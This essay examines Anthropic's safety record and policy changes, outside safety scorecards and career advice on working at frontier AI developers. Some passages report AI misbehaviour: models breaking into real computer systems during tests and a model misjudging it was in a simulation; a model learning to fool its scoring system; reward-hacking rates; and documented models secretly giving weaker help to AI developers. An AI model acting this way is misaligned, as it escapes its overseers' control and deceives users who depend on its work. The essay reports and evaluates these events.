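The second step would fail if results from smaller or older models turned out to carry over well. Even if it holds, it shows only that researchers need access to frontier models, and a company can give that access to outside researchers, as Anthropic does when the UK AI Security Institute tests its models. A government laboratory could have run the same experiment on a borrowed model. The second step therefore justifies competing only if other developers would refuse to share their models, or if the research has to happen inside a company to affect what it builds. Anthropic claimed something like the latter, that an organisation needs practice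 at putting new safety research into real systems quickly.

### A race to the top

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Anthropic's main tool for starting one is its responsible scaling policy, published rules that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to protect a model better against misuse and theft if the model could, for example, help people make biological weapons. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving ASL-4 and above for later.

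Rivals soon adopted similar documents. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts these frameworks as successes of its policy, along with laws in California and New York and a European code of practice that require developers to publish such frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* agrees that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws.

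Anthropic can't take all the credit. METR was also promoting the idea in 2023, and the British government asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Rivals might well have written something similar without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later.

The clearest change in conduct was at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who works there and helped METR develop the idea, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The defence relies on classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. Teams with other priorities had to build these into the product, deal with false alarms and decide on customers' requests for exemptions. Because the goal was published, the people in charge of safety could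 insist that this work be done.

Karnofsky is hardly neutral, since he is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. But he says openly that he isn't sure the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and that he worries Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of model weights led it to neglect duller kinds of security.

The evidence about rivals is weaker. Anthropic points out that some other companies, including OpenAI, now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. This is a real change in conduct, but a fairly easy one. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier developer will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and he thinks a company that adopted one just to look good would abandon it once it became inconvenient. If he is right, rivals will copy easy precautions but will adopt difficult ones only if the law requires them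 to.

Even Anthropic's conduct doesn't always match its documents. It first deployed models with the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), its classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, in a risk report that its policy required. This counts in favour of the policy, though the lapse had lasted eleven months.

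Anthropic concedes that the other half of the third step, informing governments, has mostly failed. It had expected to have clear evidence of danger to show the world whenever a model reached a capability threshold. But by May 2025 it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little biological risk, and nine months later it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. An extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

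Anthropic's original argument in 2023 included a promise to sound the alarm if safety turned out to be unsolvable. It also warned that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems existed. A company that can't tell whether it has crossed its own danger threshold may not sound the alarm in time. This seems to be the weakest part of Anthropic's case, and most of the evidence against it came from the company.

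### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Some people concluded from Anthropic's early years that it had promised not to push the frontier. The 2023 essay makes no such promise, but it could easily have given that impression. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it had started releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. In early 2024, it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

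An employee who had joined Anthropic because she thought it would stay slightly behind the frontier was wrong about what she was helping to do. Anthropic's own statements had encouraged the mistake, even if the company arguably broke no commitment on a strict reading of them.

Some departing Anthropic employees also signed non-disparagement clauses, as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company was removing the clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), such a clause may not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. These terms are much better than OpenAI's old agreements, but a clause could still cover other criticism, such as a complaint about how much power the company is gaining.

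In June 2026, users noticed a passage in the documentation for two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the passage, the models would identify requests for help developing frontier language models and give less effective answers without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026). Someone worried about an AI race might welcome a limit on how much Claude helps other developers. Hiding the limit was harder to defend, because researchers could have relied on deliberately weakened work and the limit also protected Anthropic's lead.

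### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy used to be a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

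The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clearly nobody else will have one soon. | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
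| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary. |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay. |

Anthropic has made no promise to wait in the most likely situation, where it is roughly level with several rivals and one of them is careless. The first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and would rarely apply while leads are short. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, each independently 80% likely to provide that evidence, the chance that all four would is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

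Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. If careful developers stopped and the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. The policy implied that future models would need protection from the best-equipped governments, and RAND, a research institute, had concluded that this level of security was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have undermined the policy.

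Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, cares more about how the old pledge affected decisions inside the company. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the business and, in his view, done little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he didn't want the company to assess the danger under that pressure.

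He also rejects the idea that other companies would have followed a pause. He thinks some would have seen it as an opportunity, and that governments without clear proof of danger would probably have concluded that Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy if others didn't adopt similar commitments, though he accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment.

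His point about pressure is persuasive, because a rule that punishes a company for finding danger gives it a reason not to look. But removing the punishment also removes much of the reason to stop. Anthropic could instead have kept the rule and let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 takes a small step in that direction. Anthropic must publish risk reports every three to six months, and if a report covers one of the most capable models and is significantly redacted, an outside expert must review it and publish an assessment, but can't stop a release.

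Version 3.0 also weakens the argument for a race to the top. Rivals that imitate Anthropic can also imitate its retreat, and Karnofsky hopes other companies will adopt similar policies. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Someone who joined because of that plan now works for a company that considers the commitment a mistake. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

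### Refusing the Pentagon

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, about Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted AI contractors to make their models available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that legislators had written the surveillance laws before AI could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covered far more than it used to.

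Amodei publicly refused to give way. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

The contract was worth at most $200 million, a small sum compared with Anthropic's 2026 revenue, and refusing it probably won the company some customers. Falling out with the government was a much larger risk. *Anthropic IPO filing* (More, 2026) describes two major disputes with Washington over the company's positions on safety, regulation and national security. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration restricted Fable and Mythos in June because it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak them, and that it had lifted the restrictions by 1 July. Nothing shows that the administration was retaliating, but a company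 that needs the government's permission to release its best models has good reason to avoid disputes with it.

Anthropic refused even though it could have argued that somebody else would supply the military anyway. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, though it said the agreement had similar limits. So Anthropic doesn't treat "others will do it" as a sufficient reason for everything. It seems to accept that argument for building powerful AI but reject it for some uses of that AI, and it has never explained the difference very clearly.

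### Pauses before and after the incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment had mistakenly left them connected. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

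Anthropic responded by pausing external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal tests. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August it had resumed most of the training. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

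These pauses followed accidents, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic was also slow to discover its accidents. According to the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), the first happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and the company began reviewing its records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

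Anthropic's better evidence of caution comes from before July. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that was learning to fool its scoring system. In April it stopped changing its main training environments for about a month, checked them, and found problems in more than 10% of them. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features until they had met strict targets. Anthropic says most teams had met them by early summer.

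A company that cared only about speed would not have done all of this, even though Anthropic also had a commercial interest in protecting its models from thieves. But the April freeze was needed because, by spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and it suspects that the faults it missed contributed to the break-ins. Anthropic was partly repairing damage done by its own haste, as one would expect of a careful company in a race.

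In August, Anthropic called for the industry to find a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible, and Amodei wrote about this in a September essay. Anthropic is now saying, in effect, that the competition it joined is moving too fast. This is consistent with its original argument, because a company can compete while wanting the whole industry to slow down. But its safety argument for competing increasingly depends on an agreement that does not yet exist.

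### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main body that could resist commercial pressure on Anthropic if it became too strong. The trust should have five trustees, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single special share that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to install directors who were willing to do so.

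The majority may also be less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of news reports, the trust chooses three of the seven directors and the other shareholders choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. If the summary is accurate, the trustees could not secure a majority of four if the founders were determined to stop them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) confirms that Daniela Amodei will sit on the committee.

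Under version 3.0 of the policy, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because its rivals' models already pose similar risks. The trust can therefore reject the argument that others will build such models anyway. But this power is limited, because the board can change the policy after only consulting the trustees.

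Nobody knows whether the trust would survive an open conflict. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's top lawyer told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's, could threaten to leave with their founders, and no charter clause prevents that. The trust is probably more useful for asking awkward questions and appointing independent-minded directors than for winning such a conflict.

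### After the stock market listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market debut on record. Its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Ordinary shareholders gained little formal power. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a company, Founder LLC, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Alphabet and Amazon each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, but their stock is non-voting. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

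This protects the founders from investors who want them to be more careful as well as from those who want them to be less careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that shareholders have to trust the founders always to do the right thing. At the offering price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with about $4 billion, and a founder who wants to give a lot to charity also has a reason to want a high share price.

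Anthropic's bills may be harder to resist than its shareholders. It has agreed to pay about $125.2 billion over five years for a single lease of equipment, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. That is

$125.2 billion ÷ 260 weeks ≈ $480 million a week,

and the rent is due whether or not Anthropic is training anything. It could use the machines to serve customers during a pause, but customers might leave if its models fell behind. On the other hand, the company's share of the money from the listing, about $79 billion, would cover this lease for roughly three years. Anthropic can afford a long pause better than ever before, while having promised to spend more than ever before.

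The fourth step of Anthropic's argument has held up fairly well so far. Anthropic fought the government, restricted its most powerful models and moved engineers away from new products, yet its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year. The step would fail if a precaution Anthropic believed necessary lost it so much business that it fell behind the frontier, which hasn't happened yet. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

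The law gives Anthropic room to pass that test. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could, for example, reject a very generous takeover bid from a buyer they considered dangerous. Only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Before the listing, shareholders needed at least 2% of the shares to sue, which would have cost billions. Delaware law requires only $2 million worth in a listed company, so a safety-minded donor or a few former employees could now sue. They would probably lose, because the courts defer to any informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary judgement could approve.

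## Safety scorecards and outside checks on developers

Most of what an applicant knows about OpenAI or Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. Several outside groups try to give applicants better information by grading developers on safety. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute has published four editions since November 2024, and in early December 2026 it still listed the July edition as its latest.

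### How the experts grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on nine companies and sort it under 37 indicators. Some of the evidence is public, such as company policies, test results and news reports, and some comes from an optional survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 study of information in technology races. Each expert grades only some of the six domains and decides how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

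Anthropic's grades show how this works:

| Domain | What it covers | What the experts thought of Anthropic | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 indicators, on tests for dangerous capabilities and on outside testing | Strong tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research, but no independent audit | C+ (2.3) |
| Current harms | 9 indicators, including safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use | Good test results and firm limits on domestic surveillance, but "questionable military engagements" | B- (2.7) |
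| Safety frameworks | 4 indicators, on how the company's published policy handles risk | The most detailed policy, weakened by the retreat from its promise to pause | B- (2.7) |
| Existential safety | 4 indicators, on plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | A plan that one expert called "sensible but entirely inadequate" | D+ (1.3) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 indicators, on company structure and whistleblowing | One of only two companies with a published whistleblowing policy | B (3.0) |
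| Information sharing | 10 indicators, on disclosure and lobbying | The only company to publish both its models' standing instructions and a description of how they should behave | B+ (3.3) |

Averaging the values of these letters gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

but the published score is 2.66. The institute seems to round each domain's average down to a letter and to use the unrounded averages for the total. It apparently rounds the total down as well, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02.

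The full results were:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
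| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Different weights would hardly change the top of this table, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. The institute says OpenAI did best on risk assessment, but by too little to change the letter grade. With the other five domains weighted equally, OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment counted for more than half the total.

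The lower rankings can change easily. Someone who cared only about extinction might leave out current harms, which would move xAI from seventh to fifth, with a score of 0.54 against 0.48 for Alibaba and 0.34 for Z.ai. These scores are calculated from rounded letter grades, so the real result could be a tie.

Weights have a larger effect on the grades themselves. If existential safety counted for half the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic would come first with an average grade of 2.05, a C. A reader who thinks extinction is practically impossible could drop that domain, and Anthropic would again come first, with 2.80, a B-.

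An applicant will probably learn more from the experts' reasons than from the total scores. For example, the experts found that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The applicant can ask about both in an interview.

### Better than its rivals, or good enough

A company can rank first without being safe enough to deserve anyone's help. Anthropic ranks first, but its plan for existential risk, the danger that most worries people like Carlsmith and Coxon, earned a D+. The institute reports that no company exceeded a C- for existential safety, but in fact none reached a C-. The grades were no better in the previous edition, in which every company got a D or an F, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025).

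Averaging the grades lets a company make up for having no good plan to control its AI by being open about other things. Yudkowsky instead requires a project to meet the minimum on every dimension. If each company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. An applicant who required at least a C in every domain couldn't work for any of them.

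Someone who has already decided to work for a developer and is choosing which one can reasonably use the ranking, but deciding whether to help at all requires an absolute standard. Even people who accept the argument that others will build the technology anyway, which can make the ranking look sufficient, should want to know the absolute grade, since it affects how hard they should push for the whole industry to stop.

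A ranking also doesn't show a decline that every company shares. If every company's score fell by half a point, Anthropic would still be first. Something like this seems to have happened with promises to pause. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned theirs, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's policy still got the best grade of the nine, and the company's overall grade was a C+ both before and after the change.

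The institute asks its experts to grade against fixed standards, so in principle the grades should fall when every company gets worse. Some grades did fall, with OpenAI going from a C+ to a C, and xAI and DeepSeek from a D to an F. Anthropic may also have improved enough in other areas to offset its retreat. But experts grading nine companies side by side must find it hard not to let the best of them set the standard.

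Russell is more pessimistic than a C+ suggests. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, he said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

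### What the experts can't see

The experts mostly see what companies choose to reveal, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess how much each company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. So the Index barely covers operational security, one of Yudkowsky's six requirements.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the edition whose survey it didn't answer. Careful companies may be more willing to fill in a safety survey. But answering is itself one of the indicators, and the answers give the experts evidence on matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblowing.

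It is also easier to check that a company has published a policy than that it follows one. The experts gave companies with no safety framework a little credit for signing general commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic". They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which they could do only because the enforcement was public. Outsiders learned from Anthropic itself that it had left its classifiers off contractors' conversations for eleven months. A company that didn't disclose a similar lapse would keep its grade, so companies can score lower for being honest.

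The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models. The experts praised OpenAI's testing programme a few weeks before the company's models escaped from one of its tests.

### Replies from developers, and the graders' own views

Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit how it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

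Mistral has a point about some indicators. It can't monitor how people use a model that runs on their own computers, or stop them from removing the safeguards. But it could publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. It also has more reason than its rivals to test a model thoroughly before release, because it can't withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

Reporters had linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. That may well be true, but it only shows that Anthropic's customer kept to Anthropic's rules. The experts were questioning whether those rules are strict enough, and they recommended stronger safeguards for military use.

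The graders have strong views about safety strategy. One argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can't be the main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another thought alignment couldn't be the main strategy either, since some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots encouraging suicidal users, arguably come from models that are too agreeable. Many researchers at these companies have based their careers on the opposite view and would give their employers' plans higher grades.

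The institute isn't neutral either. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised. An applicant who, like Carlsmith, had reasons not to sign the statement might not want to mark an employer down for not endorsing it. But this one indicator can't have changed the overall grades much.

### Other scorecards

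Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone. He listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, grouped them into categories, and scored each company on each action. He weighted the actions and categories by how much they mattered for safety and how much they revealed about a company. Stein-Perlman (2025) called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

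Stein-Perlman announced a new version of his scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant and got no answer.

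When one person publishes their weights, a reader who disagrees can see what to change, which isn't possible when a panel keeps its weights private. A panel is less likely, though, to reflect one person's blind spots. AI Lab Watch also seems to be no longer maintained. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave the scorecard's last update as September 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An applicant can still use AI Lab Watch's list of actions to find questions to ask, but the scores are too old to rely on.

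The two scorecards also overlap. The institute used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research and took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, another nonprofit that rates developers. If all three agree about a company, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

A newer tracker from Gray Swan, a safety start-up, assesses models but not developers' policies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that it covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best on another benchmark, which measures how often hidden instructions in a document can take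 over a model.

A single grade for a company can hide large differences between its models. Test results are harder to improve with a well-written policy, although developers can tune their models to the tests. The tracker has a possible conflict of interest, because Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, and an Nvidia model did worst on hidden instructions, so working with Gray Swan evidently doesn't guarantee a good result.

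An applicant could use these figures to ask what a team is doing about a specific fault, but they are much less useful for judging whether the company would delay a release to fix it.

### Legal duties

Developers can let outsiders in voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, now allows embedded evaluators in at least some form, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. But a company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. Legal duties don't weaken when a company's rivals become less careful, so they can stop safety standards from declining across the industry, which a ranking would miss.

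The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, roughly two weeks' rent on its largest known equipment lease. The power to order a model withdrawn from the European market is therefore probably a stronger threat than the fine.

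European law is weaker on models that a company uses only internally. The institute's experts found that the companies' own testing was also weaker for these models. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after some period of broad use inside the company.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The institute's experts found that almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. An auditor with legal backing should be able to see evidence that a volunteer panel can't. But if auditors check only whether a developer follows its own policy, a company with a weak policy will pass easily. The panel also warned that laws like these will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously.

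Applicants can check whether a prospective employer has faced European enforcement action, but a clean record means very little while the enforcement powers are only months old. The first audits that Illinois requires will not come until 2028. Until then, applicants can ask who checks the company's safety tests, who pays those checkers, and whether they are free to publish a bad result.

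## Career advice on which roles to take

A scorecard grades a whole company, but two jobs there may have opposite effects on the risk, such as guarding the model weights and finding a cheaper way to train the next model. The most detailed public advice on telling such jobs apart is a review by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The review's overall recommendation has always been "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours first published the review in June 2023, Arden Koehler posted a rewritten version in August 2024, and the organisation has made smaller additions since.

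80,000 Hours discloses its ties to the AI industry. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours also advertises jobs at frontier AI developers. Even so, it advises most of its readers against taking most of the jobs these companies offer.

### Five questions for an applicant

The review doesn't set out steps, but its advice amounts to five questions:

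1. Does the job itself aim to reduce catastrophic risk?
2. If it doesn't, is the company responsible enough that helping it succeed does good?
3. Can this person keep her own judgement while she works there?
4. Could she do as much good somewhere else?
5. Is she able to leave?

Four kinds of job pass the first question: technical safety research, some AI governance work, designing and running the company's safety policies, and information security. 80,000 Hours thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer is making the world more dangerous. It also recommends Buck Shlegeris's essay *Ten people on the inside*, about what a few safety staff could do at an incautious company.

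Nearly every other job mainly makes the company more successful and brings powerful AI sooner. These jobs include sales, recruitment, design and the research that makes models stronger. 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding them unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

A job title can understate or overstate how much the job reduces risk. An operations manager who gets the safety team what it needs from the rest of the company is probably useful. But 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try out for different ones. An applicant should therefore find out what she would be doing and who could reassign her.

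80,000 Hours judges the company mainly by actions that require it to give something up, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, and gives less weight to what staff say. Most staff are honest, but people who distrust a company's decisions tend not to work there, so staff are a biased sample.

The third question may be the hardest to answer honestly. The review favours people who understand the risks very well, question their own impact, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, but few people think of themselves as easily swayed by money or friends. The practical advice is more useful because it doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Employees should keep friends outside the company and avoid talking only to people whose income depends on its success.

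She should also be able to afford to resign. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2023 having enough savings to cover six to twelve months of expenses. The current review gives no figure but recommends that employees keep asking whether they could still switch jobs. Writing down in advance what would make her resign might also help, since it is easy to get used to small disappointments one at a time.

### The rule against acceleration

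For work that doesn't directly target risk, 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid a job if one of its main effects would be to speed up the arrival of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did). If it arrives sooner, there is less time to learn how to make it safe. 80,000 Hours calls the rule "pretty reasonable" while nobody knows how to do that, but doesn't treat it as decisive.

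The main exception is work that reduces risk by more than its side effects increase it. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research qualifies, though people who know the field disagree about which parts. Another exception is work at an unusually responsible company. If that company gets ahead, it may discourage or pre-empt less careful ones, so helping it could be good even though AI arrives sooner. Anyone relying on this exception has to believe that such a company exists and that they have identified it correctly.

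The review also ranks kinds of capabilities work by how much they speed up AI progress. Training larger models on more data comes first, and better architectures and algorithms are also important. Work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning a model for a product, ranks lower because 80,000 Hours expected the next generation's performance to depend more on scale, data and algorithms. This ranking is now out of date, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and by 2026 was so important that OpenAI counted delays to its largest reinforcement learning runs as delays to frontier research. An engineer who chose a post-training team in 2024 to avoid speeding up AI progress may now be doing work that is central to it.

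### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours says it decided on the rewrite in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies. Most of the events it cites happened at OpenAI, including the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman and the superalignment team's missing computing power.

The 2023 version was more favorable to working at these companies. 80,000 Hours then thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm. Its strongest warning covered only a few kinds of work, such as marketing, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient. The rewrite extended that warning to the great majority of jobs. The 2023 version also listed the chance to shape a developer's approach as one of the main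 attractions, while the current one says influencing the company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

Some of the review's judgements about companies date from summer 2024, when it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders. A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as examples of frontier companies. The review also says that Meta, unlike the other three, hasn't created policies to reduce catastrophic risks. Meta has since published a safety framework, though outside experts gave it only a C-. For comparisons between companies, the review refers readers to AI Lab Watch, which has stopped updating its scores. The review still describes the legal fight over the OpenAI nonprofit's control, which is now over, as continuing into 2025.

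The advice about timing may be the most outdated. The review was written for people who could expect to have time to prepare. It expects transformative AI "potentially in the next few decades", and says that for people early in their careers, career capital (the skills, connections and credentials that make someone more useful later) can matter more than the direct effects of a job. But Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2026, says that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. If it is, a junior researcher who plans to spend three years learning at a developer and then switch to safety will be too late. Rodriguez admits that there may be more time, but a plan that depends on it is still risky.

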